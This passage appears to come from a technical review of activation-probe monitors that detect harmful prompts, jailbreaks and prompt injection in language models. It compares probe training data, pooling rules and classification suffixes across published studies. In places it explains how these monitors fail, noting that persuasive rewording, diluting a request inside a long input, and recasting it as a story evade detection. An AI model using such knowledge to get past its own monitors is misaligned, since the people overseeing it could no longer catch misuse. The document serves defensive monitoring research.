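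Subtracting one average from the other gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. On Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either direction to the activations of harmless prompts made the models refuse some of them. On Llama 3, the refusal rate rose to 94% with the harmfulness direction and to 100% with the refusal direction, each at its best layer. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models.

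To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless prompts, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful prompts, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't. This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged, because it may just make the word "No" more likely.

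*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines an attack in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. On four small models, harmful prompts that the model answered had average probe scores between 0.91 and 0.98, compared with 0.04 to 0.12 for benign prompts. The attack adds its text after the prompt, so it cannot change the prompt's activations. Most jailbreaks alter the prompt, so its activations may change.

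### Predictions for an unseen family

A simplified probe shows why the training labels matter for transfer. Let h be 1 if the activations signal harm and 0 otherwise, and let d be 1 if the prompt uses a disguise seen in training and 0 otherwise. The probe computes z = a·h + c·d and flags the prompt if z exceeds 2. Suppose the training data contain only plain benign prompts and disguised harmful ones. Weights of a = 1 and c = 3 separate the two groups perfectly, and so do a = 3 and c = 1.

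| Prompt | h | d | z if a = 1, c = 3 | z if a = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain benign (in training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, known disguise (in training) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Benign, known disguise | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Harmful, new disguise | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Harmful, new disguise that halves the harm signal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Innocuous piece of a harmful task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

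The probe that relies on the disguise misses every new disguise. The probe that relies on harm catches a new disguise unless it also weakens the harm signal. Neither catches a piece of a harmful task if the piece itself shows no sign of harm. Adding plain harmful and disguised benign prompts to the training data would rule out the first set of weights, because z would have to exceed 2 for harm alone and stay below 2 for a disguise alone. Real activations are messier, and the false-alarm rate on disguised benign prompts was still 26.2% after training on all four cells.

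A probe that tracks refusal should do worst on successful jailbreaks, the attacks that matter most, because they prevent the refusal. It would mainly flag attempts that the model would have refused anyway.

Zhao and colleagues partly tested the prediction about harm. Their detector, Latent Guard, compares a prompt's activation at the end of the user's message with the average activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The harmful examples came from collections of undisguised requests, so every jailbreak family in the test was unseen. The table shows the share of successful jailbreaks that Latent Guard caught on each model.

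| Model | Optimized suffixes | Persuasive rewording | Jailbreak templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

Persuasive rewording was the hardest type of jailbreak to detect on both Llama models, and Zhao and colleagues found that it sometimes turned the harmfulness score negative. Suffixes and templates more often suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal in place. Llama Guard 3 did much worse on persuasion, catching between 0% and 17.8%. The evaluation has no benign requests inside jailbreak templates, so the 100% detection rate on templates could partly be a reaction to the template. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies more between risk categories than the refusal direction does, so a detector of harm may transfer poorly to a topic absent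 from its training data.

Even a probe that tracks harm well may miss the attacks that succeed. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) varies harmful intent and disguise independently while keeping the underlying goal fixed. It computes separate AUROCs for distinguishing harmful from benign prompts and successful from failed attacks. According to its subtitle, internal harmfulness scores "anti-rank" successful jailbreaks, meaning that attacks that work tend to score lower than attacks that fail. We would expect this from the simplified probe if attacks often succeed by weakening the harm signal.

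## Surface cues that probes learn instead of harm

Probes can also learn the wrong property from prompts that contain no jailbreak. If most harmful training prompts contain words like "bomb", or begin with "How can I", a probe can separate them from the benign ones by these features alone. Such features are surface cues, meaning that they correlate with the harmful label in the training data but don't make a request harmful. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes for malicious prompts mostly learn surface cues, and that their high published scores are therefore misleading.

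### The argument of "False Sense of Security"

Wang and colleagues tested open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the last layer's activations at the last token of each prompt.

They first reproduced the good results by combining one malicious dataset with one benign dataset and keeping 20% of the prompts for testing. Accuracy was above 98% for every combination. They then tested on datasets not used in training. The benign training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the probe classified correctly for five of the 14 combinations of model and training set.

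| Model | Malicious training set | Familiar data | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |

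HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them equals the detection rate. The Qwen2.5-14B row has the best results on both sets among the 14 combinations. Larger models didn't do better, judging by the two Llama models.

To test whether classifying the familiar data required activations, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences. The classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, mostly above 95%, so a classifier with no access to the model could do almost as well as the probe.

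Next, they removed the harm from the malicious prompts and kept the sentence structure. GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". With AdvBench and Alpaca as training data, the Llama-3.1-8B probe had classified 99.5% of the original AdvBench prompts correctly. It recognised only 20.6% of the cleaned ones as benign and flagged the rest. Across three models and four malicious datasets, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the cleaned prompts. (The paper's wording is inconsistent about which answer counts as correct here, but only this reading fits its conclusions.)

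GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts while keeping their harmless meaning, and the share that the probes recognised as benign rose to between 82.7% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions with alarming words. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn instructional phrasing and trigger words, and that this weakness is inherent to probing.

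### How much follows from these results

The results on the cleaned prompts are good evidence that these probes relied on surface cues, because a probe that tracked harm would not flag most of a set of harmless requests. But the claim about probing in general is much stronger, and the experiments leave other explanations open.

The choice of training data may explain why the ForbiddenQuestions probes failed on AdvBench and HarmBench. Alpaca, the benign training set, consists largely of commands, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. The harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench are mostly commands. A probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful and commands as benign would do almost perfectly on the training mixture and miss nearly all of AdvBench and HarmBench, which is roughly what the ForbiddenQuestions probes did. This explanation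 is untested, and the probes would still be relying on a surface cue. However, the cue would come from one pairing of datasets, and a developer could remove it by adding benign questions and harmful commands.

More varied training data helped unevenly in Fomin's leave-one-out tests, where a Llama-3.1-8B probe that also used the last layer was trained on 16 other datasets. It flagged 90.8% of AdvBench, compared with 41.7% in the table, but only 42.8% of HarmBench, compared with 29.0%. The AdvBench result may be partly due to HarmBench, a similar dataset that stayed in the training data.

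The low detection rates also combine two different failures. The probe may have lost the ability to rank harmful prompts above benign ones, or the scores on the new data may all have shifted below the threshold. In the second case, the detection rate could fall to zero while the AUROC stayed at 1. Wang and colleagues report no AUROC, but the results on Dolly limit what it could have been. At its threshold, the Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on BeaverTailsEval flagged 14% of Dolly and 29% of HarmBench. Suppose we pair every HarmBench prompt with every Dolly prompt:

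- In the best case, the harmful prompt scores lower only when the probe missed it and flagged the benign one. This happens in 0.71 × 0.14, or about 10%, of pairs, so the AUROC is at most 0.90.
- In the worst case, the harmful prompt scores higher only when the probe flagged it and passed the benign one. This happens in 0.29 × 0.86, or about 25%, of pairs, so the AUROC is at least 0.25.

A detection rate of 29% is therefore compatible with anything from fairly good to very bad ranking, but a different threshold would not have made these probes usable. The Gemma-3-27B probe in the table flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench, so any threshold low enough to catch even one HarmBench prompt would flag at least 10.2% of Dolly's ordinary instructions.

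The false alarms on XSTest have the same ambiguity. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* compares two probes on this test set, one trained on AdvBench alone and the other on both AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, a second set of harmful requests. Their AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.79 and 0.78, but the first flagged 12% of the safe prompts and the second flagged 64%. A false-alarm rate of 64% is therefore little evidence of how well a probe ranks prompts.

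The paraphrasing experiment had no harmful prompts as a control, so a probe that labels anything with unfamiliar wording as benign would also score 100%. This is a real possibility, because the probes labelled most of the unfamiliar harmful prompts in the earlier test as benign. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would have shown whether the probes could still detect them. Some of the cleaned prompts may also read like misspelt or coded versions of the original request, because GPT-4o was told to use harmless words that sound or look like the dangerous ones, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Flagging those prompts is less clearly a mistake.

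### Missing from the probe or missing from the model

Even if a probe relies on surface cues, the activations may still contain a better signal. To look for one, Wang and colleagues trained probes at the first, a middle and the last layer of three models, but detection on AdvBench was poor at every layer. The rates for Llama-3.1-8B were 23.3%, 31.7% and 41.7%, respectively. The middle layer was the best of the three for the smallest Gemma model (38.4%) and for Qwen2.5-14B (46.0%). On the Gemma model, they also tried logistic regression and a small neural network in place of the support vector machine, and all three classifiers labelled only about 23% to 30% of the cleaned prompts as benign.

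These comparisons make it unlikely that the last layer or the support vector machine caused the failure. But every version learned from the same kind of mixture, and any classifier trained on a mixture that rewards a surface cue is likely to learn that cue. The mixtures were also easy to classify. Even first-layer probes reached 94.2% to 97.9% on familiar data, although the model has had little opportunity at that depth to combine information from different tokens. The layer comparison also didn't vary which token's activations the probes read, although Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the user's message and at the end of the added chat tokens carry different information.

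Wang and colleagues also asked the models whether each prompt was malicious. Three models answered correctly for 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts and for at least 99.8% of the benign ones. The models can therefore recognise harm in these prompts, so the probes' weakness must have another cause. Part of the explanation could be that asking the question makes the model compute an answer that may not exist in its activations on the prompt alone.

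An experiment by David and Fomin falls between the two methods. They add a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify it, then apply a probe at the end of the instruction, before the model writes anything. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the AUROC on HarmBench, a dataset left out of training, from 0.81 to 0.91. Over nine left-out datasets, the average gain was 3.8 points on Llama and 3.2 on a Gemma model, but only 0.6 on a Qwen model whose scores were already high. On Llama, an instruction to sort the message into meaningless classes named "A" and "B" gave a gain of 3.6 points, almost as much as one that named the classes "malicious" and "benign", so the gain can't come from attack vocabulary in the instruction. David and Fomin still decline to claim that their probe detects actual harmfulness.

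Wang and colleagues also plot the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Malicious prompts and their cleaned versions overlap in the plots. This is only weak evidence that the activations don't distinguish them, because a difference in harm could lie along a direction with less variation.

### Prompts that share their alarming words

A better test of what a probe has learned uses training data in which the words don't give away the label. Marios Tsatsos ran such a test in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, using XSTest as the training data. XSTest has 250 safe prompts of ten types, such as homonyms, figurative language and historical events, and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?"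 is not.

Tsatsos sorted the 450 prompts into eight groups so that each safe type was in the same group as its unsafe counterpart. He left out one group at a time and used only the other seven to train a logistic regression and choose the layer. He did this for four base models, using the average activation over each prompt's last eight tokens as the probe's input.

For comparison, he trained text-only classifiers on the same groups. They use TF-IDF, which weights each word, word pair or short sequence of characters by how often it occurs in a prompt and how rare it is elsewhere. The best classifier used sequences of three to five characters.

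The second test used 2,474 prompts from other sources, with probes trained on all of XSTest. OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, supplied 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that its moderation process judged safe, and 655 that the process judged toxic. The other 500 were ordinary Alpaca instructions. The OR-Bench AUROCs in the table compare OR-Bench's toxic prompts with its safe ones.

| Classifier | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Safe but alarming prompts flagged |
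|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | not reported | not reported |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |

On XSTest, the probes beat the text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in every group on every model, which is direct evidence that probes can learn more than trigger words. On OR-Bench, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and on Llama-3.1-8B it was small enough to be due to chance. The probes also flagged about a third of the safe but alarming prompts at their default threshold, so they still responded partly to how harmful a prompt sounds.

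The same probes looked accurate when the benign prompts were ordinary Alpaca instructions. They flagged at most 3% of these instructions and separated toxic prompts from them with an AUROC between 0.944 and 0.998. Their scores also shifted between datasets, so a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

The training set is small, and the eight test results aren't independent because the training groups overlap. The labels for OR-Bench come from automated or operational moderation, so some of the "safe" prompts that the probes flagged may be borderline. The pattern across the four models is therefore stronger evidence than any single figure.

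Tsatsos mainly asked whether a probe still works on a new model trained from the one it was built on. He applied the probes, without retraining them, to a reasoning model and a chat model derived from each base model. The probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

### A text-only baseline as a routine check

Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier is an easy way to check whether a test set can measure anything beyond vocabulary, and many can't. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak data without using activations. In contrast, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that a word-statistics classifier did significantly worse than a probe at detecting conversations where a lot is at stake for the user. Both the classifier and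 the probe were trained on synthetic conversations, so the words that identified the label in training may have been less useful on the evaluation sets.

Some developers still rely on the kind of result that Wang and colleagues criticise. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on a third benchmark for probes on Llama-3.1-8B. It concludes that safety information is linearly separable in the model's activations. The probes may well have learned something about harm, but they could also get these scores on held-out prompts from the training datasets by learning the datasets' typical wording.

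The baseline has to use the surface cues present in the data. For detectors of prompt injection in AI agents, the main cue can be a text's position in the conversation. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) examines the usual test, which compares the moment after an agent reads an injection with other moments in the same attacked conversation. A classifier trained on only four numbers for position in the conversation and three for text lengths, with no access to the text or activations, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this test. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00.

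### Matched pairs and hard negatives

The most direct remedy is to change the training data so that the surface cue no longer predicts the label. Matched contrast pairs do this by pairing a harmful prompt with a benign one that is otherwise as similar as possible. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) recommends starting from a public example, putting both versions in the same frame, and changing only the text that decides the label. Both versions must also be on the same side of the train-test split.

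Kale and Vishwanath did this for prompt injection, using a benchmark that simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications. For each attack in the training data, they added a clean twin (the same moment in the same task without the injection) and a look-alike, in which a harmless notice is formatted like an attack. They also included some attacks without special formatting in the malicious class, so that formatting alone would not predict the label. The table shows median results over six open models on applications absent from training.

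| Share flagged | Standard probe, familiar applications | Matched data, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Matched data, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks without formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

Most of the improvement came from the matched data. The probes with matched data also used a differently trained classifier, but that classifier still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications when trained on the standard data. Each type of example mainly removed the cue it targeted. Adding only twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22% but left those on look-alikes at 89%. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12% but left those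 on twins at 37%.

In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the detection rate for unformatted attacks fell from 95% to 58%. Part of this drop is a threshold effect, because scores were lower overall and the matched probe ranked these attacks above their twins better than the standard probe did (AUROC 0.85 versus 0.78). Training on the same data also improved a text-only filter, so the improvement is not specific to activations. In familiar applications, the filter flagged 81% of look-alikes after standard training and 4% after training with matched examples.

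Hard negatives work in a similar way without exact pairing. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a detector trained on plain harmful requests that flagged 78% of harmless prompts inside a jailbreak template. After its developers added such prompts to the benign training data, the detector flagged no harmless templated prompts and still caught all the harmful prompts, with or without the template. But the harmless test prompts used the same sort of template as the added training prompts, so the result doesn't show how the detector would handle an unfamiliar one. The method didn't work at one location in another model.

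Adding more kinds of harmful prompts without similar benign ones can increase false alarms. When MaliciousInstruct was added to a probe's AdvBench training data, its average score for unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 0.49 to 0.89, but its average for safe ones also rose, from 0.21 to 0.61.

Developers therefore try to collect several kinds of benign data. For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues used anonymised user traffic, data from capability tests, and synthetic prompts written for unrelated purposes. Their hard negatives include questions about how historical security breaches happened, requests to review code for flaws, and long conversations about security that resemble a gradual attack but never become malicious. Relying on a single source of benign data is risky even for setting a threshold. The middle-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* had a threshold meant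 to block 1% of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26% of the benign prompts in a safety benchmark.

Hard negatives may only fix false alarms on prompts like themselves. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested this on text-based prompt-injection detectors. Additional hard negatives almost eliminated false alarms on benign prompts curated for the benchmark. On security-related benign prompts from public collections, most false alarms remained, and adding more hard negatives of the same kind didn't help. No threshold gave an F1 score of at least 0.95 together with a false-alarm rate of 10% or less on the public prompts. Even at its most favourable threshold, the best of the three detectors they trained flagged about 23% of the public prompts. Shire and Kim did not test whether hard negatives from the public collections would fix these false alarms.

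## How layer, position and pooling affect transfer

Two probes trained on the same prompts and labels can transfer very differently if they use different layers, tokens or pooling rules. These choices may hardly matter on short prompts that resemble the training data, but they matter a lot when a harmful request appears inside a long document.

### The pooling rules

The table lists the common pooling rules and the kind of input each suits. Here z[j] is the probe's score for token j, and n is the number of tokens in the input.

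| Rule | Score for the whole input | Suits harm that |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | z[n] | the final token's activation already reflects |
| Mean | (z[1] + … + z[n]) / n | runs through most of the input |
| Exponential moving average | the largest m[j], where m[j] = α·z[j] + (1 − α)·m[j−1] and m[0] = 0 | fills several tokens in a row |
| Attention | a[1]·z[1] + … + a[n]·z[n], where a[j] = e^(s[j]) / (e^(s[1]) + … + e^(s[n])) | sits in tokens that training has taught the probe to weight heavily |
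| Hard max | the largest z[j] | shows strongly in a single token |
| Rolling window | the largest average of T neighbouring scores | fills a passage of about T tokens |

In the moving average, α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, each token counts half as much as the one after it. In attention pooling, s[j] is a second score that determines how much token j counts. It is computed with its own learned weights, and the resulting shares a[j] add up to 1.

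Suppose that a 10,000-token prompt contains a harmful request of 20 adjacent tokens. The probe scores each harmful token +5 and every other token −1, and the system flags the prompt if the pooled score is above 0. The mean is (20 × 5 − 9,980) / 10,000 = −0.988, almost the same as the −1 of an entirely benign prompt, so the system misses the attack. The hard max and the best ten-token window both score +5, and the moving average with α = 0.5 exceeds 4.99 after ten harmful tokens.

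Attention pooling can detect a few harmful tokens in a short prompt but miss them in a much longer one. Suppose a probe scores each harmful token 5 and each benign token −1, and gives each harmful token 499 times the weight of a benign one. In a 1,000-token prompt, 20 harmful tokens get 91% of the total weight, and the pooled score is 4.46. In a 10,000-token prompt they get half the weight, and the score is 2. In a million-token prompt they get about 1%, and the score falls to −0.94. A probe trained on short prompts could therefore do very well in testing and still fail on long ones.

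Rules that take the maximum score avoid this dilution, but each additional token or window adds another chance of a false alarm. If each window of a benign prompt has a 0.01% chance of crossing the threshold, and the windows are independent, a prompt with 1,000 windows triggers a false alarm with probability 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. With 10,000 windows, the probability is 63%. Neighbouring windows overlap and their scores are correlated, so the real rate would be lower, but it still grows with length. A developer can raise the threshold to compensate, but the detector will then miss weaker signals.

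The best pooling rule depends on where the evidence lies in the text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, the label depended on the whole conversation, and attention pooling and the mean did better than the hard max and the rolling window. The last-token probe did consistently badly. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that max pooling did better than the mean at detecting false statements in long answers, where an error may occupy only a few words. On Mistral-Nemo, max pooling's lead over the mean grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUROC points when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. On an 8-billion-parameter model, whose answers stayed much shorter, the lead was about one point at both limits.

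The pooling rule used in deployment should also match the one used in training. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions for sentiment and truthfulness at the last token, then scored every token and kept the maximum. The AUROC fell in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10. The experiment included no directions fitted across all the tokens, so it isn't evidence against max pooling itself.

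### The Gemini study

The most detailed evidence on pooling comes from the cyber-misuse probes of Kramár and colleagues, which used activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The published breakdown of the training data lists 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and only 41 multi-turn attacks. Several kinds of prompt in the test data were absent from training, validation, or both.

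| Kind of prompt | In training | In validation | In test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Short hard negatives about security | yes | no | yes |
| Benign multi-turn security chats | yes | no | yes |
| Ordinary long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | yes | no | yes |
| Long attacks | no | no | yes |
| Short attacks with public jailbreaks applied | no | no | yes |
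| Automated red teaming | no | no | yes |

Even the ordinary short prompts differed between stages. Those in the training set came from one Google product, and those in the validation and test sets came from another. The validation prompts were unrelated to coding, while the test prompts were all coding requests.

The long benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of code repositories. To make long attacks, the researchers inserted a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They kept only 436 of these 2,147 prompts for the clean evaluation because the rest reused requests from the training data. For the red-teaming set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as stories. An automated rater then checked that the response to each story was at least as harmful as the response a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the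 original request.

The researchers set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates on the validation data, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. The validation data contained only short prompts, so the threshold could not account for the extra false alarms that longer prompts cause. For each type of probe, the researchers trained 100 versions with different random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error.

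The next two tables give the main results. Kramár and colleagues chose the "selected" probe for further experiments. It passes each activation through a small neural network, computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens, and takes the highest average. MultiMax uses several sets of weights, takes the hard max for each and adds the results. AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program to improve its score, searched through about 2,500 probe designs. The last three rows are Gemini models instructed to classify the prompt.

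| False-alarm rate | Ordinary short | Short hard negatives | Ordinary long | Benign multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 4.7% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Selected | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
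| AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 0.2% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 0.2% | 13.1% |

| Miss rate | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Public jailbreaks | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
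| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Selected | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
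| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The first two rows isolate the effect of pooling. The researchers trained both probes with mean pooling and switched one to a moving average only when scoring new prompts. With the moving average, the miss rate fell from 99.1% to 1.7% on long attacks and from 70.5% to 3.0% on public jailbreaks, perhaps because many jailbreaks surround the request with other text, which dilutes it in the mean. But the moving-average probe also flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and 75.4% of benign security chats. The published rates for security chats fit a set of only 61, of which the moving-average probe would have flagged 46 and the selected probe 7, so small differences in that column mean little.

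As the worked example predicts, attention pooling had almost the same miss rate on public jailbreaks as the selected probe but missed 87.9% of long attacks. The paper's text says that attention probes give too many false alarms on long inputs, but its results show a high miss rate and no false alarms there. Replacing the attention average with a hard max after training eliminated the misses on long attacks, but the probe then flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts.

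The selected probe is a reasonable compromise for long inputs. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts, although its training data contained no long prompts. It did worse on the other shifts, missing 26.3% of multi-turn attacks and 42.5% of the red-teaming stories. No choice of pooling gave both a low miss rate and few false alarms on the stories.

The Gemini classifiers were not clearly better than the selected probe. Flash missed fewer multi-turn and red-teaming attacks, but it missed more public jailbreaks and flagged about twice as many hard negatives. Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks.

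Kramár and colleagues rank the classifiers by a single error that combines all the test rates, using the same weights as for the threshold. Flash has the lowest error at 2.04%, followed by Pro at 2.21% and the attention probe with long training prompts at 2.38%. AlphaEvolve scores 2.53%, the selected probe 2.64% and the mean probe 6.18%. The researchers found no significant difference between the selected probe and AlphaEvolve's design. Applying the stated weights to the nine rates in the tables gives about 4.2% for the selected probe rather than 2.64%, so the calculation must involve some further step, and the separate rates are safer to rely on.

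The weights also affect the separate error rates because they move the thresholds. An earlier version of the analysis gave a missed attack a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weight, the selected probe flagged 1.6% of benign security chats but missed 39.4% of multi-turn attacks and 69.6% of the red-teaming stories.

Training on long prompts also solves the long-context problem. The attention probe trained on them missed only 1.3% of long attacks. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the training hardware, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. The window-based probes get similar results without this added expense.

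Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a Gemini model handles the uncertain ones. With Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower test error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The accuracy gain is less certain than the cost saving, because the confidence intervals overlap and the researchers traced the cost-error curve on the test data.

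These results cover one kind of misuse and one family of models, and outsiders can't inspect the data. On nine public classification datasets with no large shift between training and test, plain attention pooling was as good as the newer designs. Those designs seem useful mainly when deployed inputs are much longer than training inputs.

### Prompted probing and the classification suffix

Developers can also change a probe's input by changing the text that the model processes. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, introduced prompted probing, in which the developer gives the model a description of the monitoring task along with the text, then trains a linear probe on the resulting activations. They recommend it where extra computation at run time is acceptable, because it needs less training data and generalizes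 well. They also found that asking the model directly is a reasonable baseline, but that probes can do substantially better given enough training data.

Their instructions all described the task, so the experiment could not show which part of an instruction helps. To find out, David and Fomin compared the classification instruction they add after the user's message with other short texts, or suffixes. The monitoring software runs the suffix on a branch of the model's stored computations for the prompt and then discards the branch, so the suffix does not affect the reply to the user and requires processing only about 29 extra tokens.

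The experiments used 13 benchmarks and three open models, leaving each dataset out of training in turn. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points, compared with no suffix, on the nine benchmarks that contain malicious prompts.

| Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
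| A request to make a decision, without a fixed format | +2.14 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| Classify the grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
| Classify the length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Classify as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

With the malicious-or-benign suffix, the AUROC rose in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. On Llama and Gemma, meaningless labels were statistically equivalent to the real ones, so David and Fomin conclude that the gain in ranking comes from asking the model to classify, not from the criterion. The grammar and length suffixes complicate this conclusion because both ask for a classification, yet on Llama one helped and the other hurt.

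A small change in the average can hide large, opposite changes on individual datasets. The request to read carefully changed Llama's average by less than half a point, but it raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88 on HarmBench and lowered it from 0.83 to 0.63 on Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a secret.

The real labels matter much more at the low false-alarm rates that deployment requires. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the Llama probe detected an average of 30.9% of attacks without a suffix, 22.5% with the A/B suffix and 50.5% with the malicious-or-benign suffix. With the real labels, the detection rate rose from 17.8% to 42.0% on Gemma, but only from 30.2% to 34.7% on Qwen. Estimates at a single strict threshold are noisy, but on Llama the real labels beat the meaningless ones on all nine datasets. Even with the best suffix, the probes missed about half or more of the attacks.

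The suffix also helped probes that pool over all tokens. At each model's main layer, the average gain for attention, MultiMax, a small neural network and the mean was between 0.4 and 4.5 points. Without a suffix, the four rules differed by at most 1.4 points on Llama, far less than in the Gemini study. The small spread is unsurprising because the benchmarks are single chat messages, which contain little other text to dilute a harmful request.

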